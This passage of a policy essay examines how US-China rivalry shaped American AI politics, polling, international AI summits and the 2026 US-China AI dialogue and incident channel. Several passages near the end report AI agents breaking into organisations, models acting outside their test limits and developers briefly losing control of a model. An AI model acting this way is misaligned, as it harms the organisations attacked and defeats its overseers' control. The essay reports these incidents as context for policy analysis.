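*Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives want Democratic presidential candidates to take up a ban on superintelligence. Steinhauser praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", though he shares their wish for a deal with China. Common Dreams describes a rival proposal from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, that relies on voluntary guidelines. The most popular part of the Sanders bill may be its creation of a new agency, since voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favour one, according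 to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*.

Casar said that some people, including in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office. The United States leads China by only a few months and could fall behind during a long pause, which is also a good reason to negotiate with China. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls to stop superintelligence from being developed elsewhere, but the American pause would not wait for either.

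Trump rejected the whole approach that week, telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead. The bill has not become law. According to Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

### Super PACs

A super PAC is a political group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give it to candidates. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched the best-known AI super PAC, Leading the Future, in August 2025. By May 2026 it had raised over $100 million. Transformer reports that the group supports candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two of its own, one for California and one to back state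 candidates who share its views. Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, puts the industry's total political spending at more than $185 million.

Supporters of AI regulation also have political funding, though apparently less than its opponents. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The group also wants to keep America ahead of China, but by restricting chip exports. Both sides therefore cite the rivalry with China, and both fund Republicans as well as Democrats.

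### What voters say

Polls on AI and China give very different impressions depending on whether they mention a trade-off. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and 72% gave it at least a 6 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). RAND took this as strong public support for treating AI as a contest the country must win, but respondents did not have to accept any trade-off to choose a high number.

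When Change Research asked voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping America's lead, most chose stricter rules. It surveyed 2,299 registered voters in March 2025 and 2,702 in April 2026. Most voters in the 2025 survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Many voters therefore want both safety and the lead, but put safety first when they have to choose.

Republican support for regulation may have fallen between the two surveys, but a change in the question's wording could also explain the difference in results. In 2025 a majority of voters in each party preferred stricter rules, while in 2026 Change Research reported only that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. The 2025 question was about making American companies less competitive globally, and the 2026 question was about possibly ceding the lead to China.

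Other polls report results by party. TIME reported on a 2024 poll in which 1,040 people were asked to choose between taking a careful approach and moving as fast as possible to be first. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked whether policy should limit rapid AI development in the United States. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done enough to regulate AI, and ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reported the results. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI.

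| Pollster or outlet | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | Prefer a careful approach to racing | 75% | 75% |
| America's New Majority Project | Prefer limits on rapid development | 66% | 64% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has regulated too little | 53% | 77% |
| Pew Research Center | American leadership is extremely or very important | 54% | 34% |

Both parties favor caution, but they differ over whether the government has done enough and how much winning matters. Each row of the table uses a different question, so the table isn't evidence of a trend from agreement in 2024 to division in 2026.

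Views of Trump may account for some of the partisan gaps. A Democrat who says the government has done too little may partly be judging his administration, and a Republican who wants America to lead may be repeating his slogan. People also tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of all adults.

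In the Fox News poll of May 2026, voters split more clearly by party over coordinating AI rules with other countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of several countries, found that Americans as a whole had no clear preference between national and international rules, while people in Britain, Germany, India, Brazil and South Africa preferred international ones. If American voters are split by party, their answers could largely cancel out in the national average.

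America's New Majority Project found that 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement to limit AI. It would therefore be hard to persuade either party's voters to support an agreement that relied on China's word. This may be why Khanna asked for inspections and Steinhauser asked for a verifiable deal.

### Does mentioning China change people's answers?

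The best test would mention China to a randomly chosen group of people but not to others, then compare Republicans' and Democrats' support for AI rules. No such experiment appears to have been published. The closest is GovAI's 2019 experiment, but even its comparison group read about an arms race with China. The experiment was based on a survey of 2,000 people, which *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also describes.

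America's New Majority Project asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

| Preferred American policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |
| Limit rapid development | 66% | 50% |

That is a large shift, although limits remained more popular. The poll probably overstates the effect of ordinary political talk, because it asked about the danger from China and then immediately repeated its earlier question. It also had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China.

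However, the shift does not seem to have widened the gap between political camps. When China was mentioned, support for fast development rose by 14 points overall and by 15 points among "New Majority" voters, the pollster's name for a coalition it contrasts with a "Left Minority". If mentioning China had mainly affected the right, the rise among New Majority voters should have been much larger than the overall rise.

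A more careful experiment, about China but not AI, supports the same conclusion. In September 2023, political scientists randomly assigned 3,335 Republicans and Democrats to read either nothing or a warning that China was the top threat to American technological competitiveness. The warning came from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. Participants then rated four policies, including higher military spending and limits on scientific exchange with China, on five-point scales.

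Every version of the warning was estimated to increase support for all four policies in both parties, even when the warning came from the other party. None of the gaps between the parties widened by a statistically significant amount. Military spending came closest to significance, with Trump's warning widening the gap by 0.2 points (p = 0.07). Biden's warning narrowed the gap on scientific exchange by 0.24 points (p = 0.03), but with 12 comparisons, one result like that could easily be chance. The warnings did not reduce dislike between Republicans and Democrats.

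A 2019 experiment by the political scientist Rachel Myrick had suggested that a warning from Trump would widen the gap between the parties. The later researchers think their results differ because the two parties had since come to agree about China. If they are right, talk of a Chinese threat could make cooperation harder without making it a partisan issue. Voters in both parties would become less willing to share research with China, and polls that measure only the gap between the parties would not show the change.

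### Agreement between the parties and splits within them

Leading members of both parties in Congress say they want to beat China in AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China" (Abiri). At a hearing in June 2026, lawmakers of both parties again supported keeping America's lead (Quaggin 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*).

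The two parties disagree about what would help the United States compete with China. At a Senate hearing a month later, Republicans pointed to China's growing research budget, while Democrats warned that Trump's funding cuts would make it harder to compete (Li (2026), in *Crawfish soup on Mars?*). ArcaMax reports that less regulation is one of the most popular Republican conclusions, and that Representative Brett Guthrie used China to argue for faster reviews at a hearing about broadband permits. Both parties had views on research spending and regulation long before the AI race, so in these cases they are mostly using China to support positions they already held.

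The divisions over AI within the Republican Party are at least as striking as those between the parties. Cruz and David Sacks argued that regulation would help China, but Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have introduced bills to restrict AI in fields such as medicine and banking. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon calls AI one of the most dangerous technologies in history. Tegmark jokes about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition". In July 2025, nearly every senator in both parties voted to drop the proposed ban on state AI laws.

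Republican voters are closer to Hawley than to Sacks. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that only 13% of 2024 Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, in a national sample and in six states, and showed them quotations without naming the speakers. Sacks's call to "do everything we can to help our companies win" got 35% agreement and 21% disagreement. Hawley's much harsher claim that AI works against "the working man" got 44% agreement.

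Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment that randomly paired a candidate's party with a position on AI. None of the positions mentioned China. Trump voters were more likely to support a candidate who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republican voters in Michigan and Louisiana were much less likely to support candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws. The survey comes from the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against such limits, but random assignment makes it harder for the institute's views to affect this result.

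Democrats are split mainly over China. Sanders rejects the idea of an AI race with China, which Axios says dominates both parties, whereas Cantwell accepts it. Khanna wants an agreement with China while serving on a committee set up to confront it. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Sanders arranged a cross-party briefing for senators on the dangers of AI in September 2026. Concerns about safety can evidently cross party lines even when concerns about China favor a different approach.

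### Jobs, data centres and distrust

Many voters have reasons to worry about AI that affect them more directly than the contest with China. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of employed Americans were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. It also found that 49% opposed a new data centre in their area, while only 21% favoured one. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill to stop data centre construction until there are national safeguards. Families angry about electricity prices and industries that need computing power could take opposite sides on it for reasons unrelated to China.

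Parents are another large group. About 80% of the people Toscano and Stone surveyed wanted AI companies to be legally liable for harm to children. At Sanders's panel, Tegmark said it made no sense to allow chatbots to harm young people because of China.

These concerns could still become partisan. If Democratic presidential candidates adopt Sanders's ban, Republicans may oppose it because Democrats support it. But AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies by March 2026, according to Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026). They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why.

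The race framing probably explains only a small part of the difference between Republican and Democratic voters on AI rules. Leaders of both parties use it, the available tests show that it moves both sides in the same direction, and loyalty to Trump or older views about regulation could produce similar gaps. It more plausibly explains why politicians who propose working with China are accused of helping it. Republicans and their allies made most of the accusations against Sanders, but a Republican who organised the same panel might well have faced them too.

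## Government talks on AI safety, 2023 to 2026

About two weeks after Bernie Sanders's panel with Chinese scientists, President Trump agreed in Beijing to hold government talks with China about AI. Since the start of his second term, he had described AI as a race that America must win, so such language does not rule out cooperation. It may still have delayed the talks or limited what the two governments could agree on. The international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 and the direct talks between the United States and China that began in Geneva in 2024 give some evidence on whether it did.

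### The summits

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which states that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" (quoted in Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Governments have signed four more texts since then, and the signatories have changed a great deal.

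| Meeting or text | Governments that signed | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Risks from the most capable models |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China but not the United States or Britain | Ethics, access and sustainability |
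| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80, including the United States and China | Spreading the benefits of AI |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Six, including France and Canada but not the United States or China | Outside testing and alerts about serious incidents |

Companies also made commitments at some of these meetings. The 16 that agreed at Seoul to publish safety frameworks included one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai). Bucknall and colleagues add that a think tank under China's industry ministry later released its own safety commitments, which 17 Chinese companies signed. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, joined the Paris Call, but Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported that the call's signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

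The number of signatures is a poor measure of cooperation. The Delhi declaration attracted the most countries, including the United States and China, but committed none of them to anything binding. The Paris Call addresses danger more directly and has six signatories. Part of the difference comes from who was invited, since Britain kept Bletchley small, but governments also seem more willing to sign a text that commits them to little.

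Rivalry with China affected the talks even when the summits were going well. At Bletchley, a smaller group without China agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The network of national AI safety institutes that the United States launched in 2024 also left China out.

### Why growth replaced risk

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, reports that the G7, a group of rich democracies, issued a statement on AI in mid-2025 that never used the word "safety". Two years earlier, the same governments had written a code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological threats.

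China is not a member of the G7, so distrust of China as a negotiating partner cannot explain why G7 governments stopped discussing risk with each other. Rivalry with China may still have contributed by making these governments want to move faster to keep up.

The timing does not fit very well either with the idea that talk of a race reliably crowds out cooperation. Kraus notes that American searches for "AI race" rose after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, yet the Bletchley and Seoul summits and the Geneva talks took place in 2023 and 2024. The Biden administration tightened its chip controls about two weeks before Bletchley and then signed a declaration there alongside China.

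A change of government explains the American part of the shift better. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance complained of "hand-wringing about safety" and singled out European laws on data protection and online platforms, under which American companies can face large fines. Kraus also points to Trump's general distrust of international organisations and to a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is a cover for left-wing policies. An administration with these views would probably have refused to sign in Paris even if China had no AI industry. Competition with China gave it another reason to refuse, and Vance warned other countries against partnering with authoritarian governments.

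France was planning its summit before Trump won the 2024 election, so his win cannot explain its approach. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose AI models, though 18 months earlier it had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to cover them. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and a French start-up, Mistral, had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and a former minister, warned that the cost of complying "could kill Mistral".

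National rivalry was part of that, along with what looks like industry pressure. The three governments wrote that they wanted European companies to have a voice in the "global race of AI". Those companies' main competitors were American. Kraus cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. A country that far behind may fear that any precaution will put it out of the contest. So treating AI as a national contest can weaken allies' support for safety rules even if no one is especially afraid of China.

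Britain refused to sign in Paris for nearly the opposite reason to America's, objecting that the text did not deal seriously enough with national security. A few days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities, so some of what Kraus calls a retreat from safety was a decision to focus on fewer risks. The United States went further when it renamed its own institute, also telling it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

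India had its own reason to talk about benefits, since most of the countries it invited do not build frontier models and worry more about getting access to them. The United States signed this time, but Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

President Macron, who had hosted the growth-focused Paris summit, launched the Paris Call 21 months later. The rivalry between the United States and China had continued, but AI agents had broken into several organisations during the summer of 2026. Those incidents are a more likely reason for his renewed interest in safety than a loss of interest in growth.

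Some cooperation also moved outside the summits. Kraus lists the first AI dialogue between Britain and China, joint testing by several national institutes, and an international scientific report on AI safety, but warns that such efforts were becoming the exception. Overall, the summits are only weak evidence that rivalry with China crowded out safety. Domestic politics and the hope of making money from AI did at least as much to crowd it out.

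### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Rivalry between the United States and China should affect their direct talks most. Biden and Xi first put AI on the agenda of one of their meetings in 2023, and their officials met in Geneva to discuss it in May 2024.

According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch. Chhabra had also worked on the chip export controls, and China used the meeting to complain about American restrictions.

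Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two governments wanted different things from the dialogue. China seemed to regard it as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as earlier climate talks had done, while the United States treated it as a specialised channel for managing security risks. If so, each side could have left Geneva thinking that the other had misunderstood what the talks were for.

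In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their public statement would still let a military use AI to detect a missile launch or recommend a response, as long as a person made the decision. Bucknall and colleagues describe the agreement more broadly, as also ruling out AI in nuclear command and control systems. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks began, calls the agreement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

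The Geneva channel ended when Trump replaced Biden. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the Americans had staffed it, and the State Department's special post for new technologies disappeared as well. A channel that depends on a few people can end when they leave, whatever their successors think of China, so the race framing may not explain the silence that followed, even though it was most prominent in 2025.

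### Three meetings in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported four days later that he and Xi had agreed to start government talks on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government mentioned the competition over technology in its account of the meeting. Leaving it out may have made agreement easier. Although the competition had not stopped Trump from agreeing to talks, six days after the visit ended he postponed his own order on voluntary testing of frontier models, citing America's lead over China.

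The talks took place in September, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, describes them as the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had attacked Sanders that spring for inviting Chinese scientists, led the American side. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the dialogue was part of the two sides' regular trade consultations. Security officials and diplomats had handled the subject in 2024, but officials who worked mainly on tariffs handled it in 2026.

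Trump and Xi then agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House published the terms late on Friday 25 September. It said the two sides would meet by November to discuss "risks and benefits related to SI", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, whether or not a system is smarter than people. China's foreign ministry issued a one-page statement, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes as light on details.

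The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. The United States tightened its chip controls the same week. On 20 November, Bessent announced on television that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The two governments' accounts match fairly well for September but much less well for November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
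|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November | A dialogue on AI in November |
| Incidents (September) | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |
| Military use (November) | Humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI | Xi said AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

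The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), only Trump uses the new term, while Xi talks about the risks of artificial intelligence. The difference is minor, but it is a reason not to assume that both governments accept everything one of them announces.

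The scope of the military pledge is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but in the same interview he limited the pledge to "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing which vehicle to hit, while the second might cover only the order to begin an attack. Xinhua's account doesn't make clear which version Xi accepted, or whether he accepted either.

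### Trump's speech and the missing session

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the assembled leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then rejected regulation, though reports differ on which kind. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool notes, has him opposing "robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's Turkish-language report *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has him opposing "globalist regulation". Only the second version would leave room for strict American rules. "Globalist" suits the audience better, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also took him to mean global rules. In both versions, he said he would not allow such regulation.

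Xi asked for cooperation on safety, but he also called AI an engine of growth and urged the region's economies to use more of it. The contrast between a cautious China and a reckless America is weaker than their leaders' remarks about regulation suggest.

It is unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he talked about the military pledge but did not mention a session. Xinhua did not mention one either, and neither government appears to have confirmed that one took place.

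By comparison, a new Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi had set up at the same series of meetings, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week. Officials might have discussed AI quietly in Shenzhen without calling it a session, but both governments would have had good reason to announce a formal one.

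### Thresholds, staff and verification

Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the incident channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. California's SB 53, which lists reportable incidents and sets deadlines for reporting them, shows what rules for the channel could look like.

Without a definition, the two governments could use the channel differently. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese company breaks into an American hospital's computers, looks around and leaves. American officials might consider that serious enough for a call, while Chinese officials might consider it an embarrassing but minor software fault. If no call came, the Americans could not tell whether Chinese officials had judged the incident unimportant, hidden it, or never heard of it.

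The last possibility is realistic. A government can pass on only what its companies tell it, and much of American developers' reporting is still voluntary. Even Australia, an American ally, learned of the Medicare breach only months later.

Nobody has said who will answer the calls. Economic officials can get quick decisions from their leaders, but they may not know whether a strange pattern of network traffic comes from an army or from a badly supervised AI agent. Placing AI within the trade talks also makes the AI dialogue depend on how those talks go. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the officials who run the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs.

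The promises about nuclear weapons and military decisions are weak for a different reason, because neither country can check whether the other keeps them. If a general approved a list of targets in a few seconds because a computer recommended it, this would look the same from outside as careful human judgement. Such promises should not reassure the other side very much, but they can still be useful because they give officers in each military something to cite when they object to a fully automatic system.

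### Which safety work can rivals share?

A government may avoid detailed cooperation because it fears giving something away. To judge when that fear is justified, Bucknall and colleagues ask whether working together on a technical subject would make AI in general more capable, help the rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

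| Kind of work | Why rivals might share it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | It mostly confirms claims that a developer has already made | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's equipment and security, or a rival could build in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols, such as safety frameworks and definitions of an incident | They write down what both sides already know | A government could push for standards that favour its own companies |
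| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and testing software | Researchers can compare results and split the cost | The same equipment can help to build more capable models |
| Evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do | Each country can build on the other's results | Testing methods can improve a rival's models, and weapons tests can reveal secrets |

They judge verification and protocols to be the less risky areas, although they don't think governments should avoid the other two.

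Sharing safety tests could be dangerous because a good test has to find the most a model can do, so testers look for ways to improve its performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which developers later built into some of their products. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 hacking tasks when testers just ask it to, and 50 when they give it better tools and instructions. A rival that sees only the scores learns that the model is dangerous, but one that also gets the tools and instructions may be able to make its own model much better at hacking the same day.

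Even the list of tasks could help a developer who wants a hacking model, because it gives them a way to measure progress. Tests for false or biased answers carry less of this risk, and so does research on how to tell whether a test is reliable.

Some safety research is also commercially valuable to a competitor. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, began partly as a way to make them safer but also made them much more useful. A government that shared every improvement of this kind would be sharing commercial progress.

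Cold War experience suggests that an AI safeguard is a good candidate for sharing if its designers can explain it without explaining how to build the model it protects. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. The two countries also tested ways to measure each other's nuclear explosions, which helped them agree on limits.

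Verification can pass this test with careful design. The Open Skies Treaty let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only using approved sensors with capped resolution. Data centre inspectors could similarly use a device that records only computing power. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden backdoors by developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

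Methods for checking how developers use their chips can be safe to share, but they are still at an early stage, and they would have to withstand tampering by a government that wanted to cheat. An agreement to slow AI development, like the one Dario Amodei wants, would depend on these methods, so it makes sense to research them well before either government is willing to accept a limit.

This suggests that the official dialogue has its priorities slightly wrong. Bessent's one specific plan was to exchange methods for testing advanced models, which are among the riskier things to share, unless he meant only general procedures. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident would be safer and would fill the most obvious gap in the channel that Trump and Xi have agreed to create.

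There are also enough people who could do the work. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese scientists were the Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors from 2017 to 2022. The numbers are small, because most American papers in the field have no foreign author, but they show that rivalry has limited cooperation between governments more than between scientists.

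### Rivalry or a shared danger?

Rivalry may be why these talks produced only thin agreements. A week before the Washington summit, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) predicted that any agreement might be superficial, because each country saw the other as the problem. The United States accused China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to copy American models, and China accused the United States of wanting a monopoly. Trump himself gave direct evidence for this reading in September, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

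Friendly governments also write vague agreements. The countries and companies behind the Paris Call had much less reason to distrust each other than Trump and Xi did, yet they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Rivalry may have made the American and Chinese texts less detailed, but they would probably have been vague anyway.

The other reading is that a shared danger led the United States and China to talk. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists that summer's incidents. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations in the same month as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and models from Google and China's Moonshot AI also acted outside the limits of their tests. By September, developers in both countries had lost control of a model, at least briefly.

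Chinese specialists made a similar case. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without official talks while such incidents were increasing. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, where she is deputy director, warns that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack. Bessent gave almost the same reason in November, saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

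The dates support this reading for the incident channel but not for the talks as a whole. Trump and Xi agreed to talk in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. They could already have been worried about the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos model, but they were also repairing their relationship in general. The same three meetings produced a trade board, a plan to cut tariffs and a promise to improve communication between the two militaries. AI may have been just another subject on which the leaders could show progress, which is how Geopolitechs thinks China treated it in 2024. The incident channel came only in September, after the summer's incidents, and deals with that kind of event.

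Rivalry probably also helped produce the channel. Rivals need one more than close allies do, because misunderstandings are most dangerous between countries that expect to be attacked. For that reason, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and some people compared the new channel to it.

Since 2024, the two governments have agreed only to keep people in charge of weapons and to warn each other when something goes wrong. None of these promises would delay a new model, restrict what a developer may build, or weaken either country's position in the race. Rivalry therefore seems to have prevented limits on AI development much more than it has prevented talks. Even that is uncertain, because the administration also rejects such limits at home, partly because of a general dislike of regulation. Clearer evidence would come from an agreement that required some trust but little sacrifice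 from either country, such as a shared definition of an incident and a named official on each side to report it to. If they cannot agree on that at their next meeting, in Miami in mid-December, or soon afterwards, the difficulty of the subject will be a less plausible explanation.
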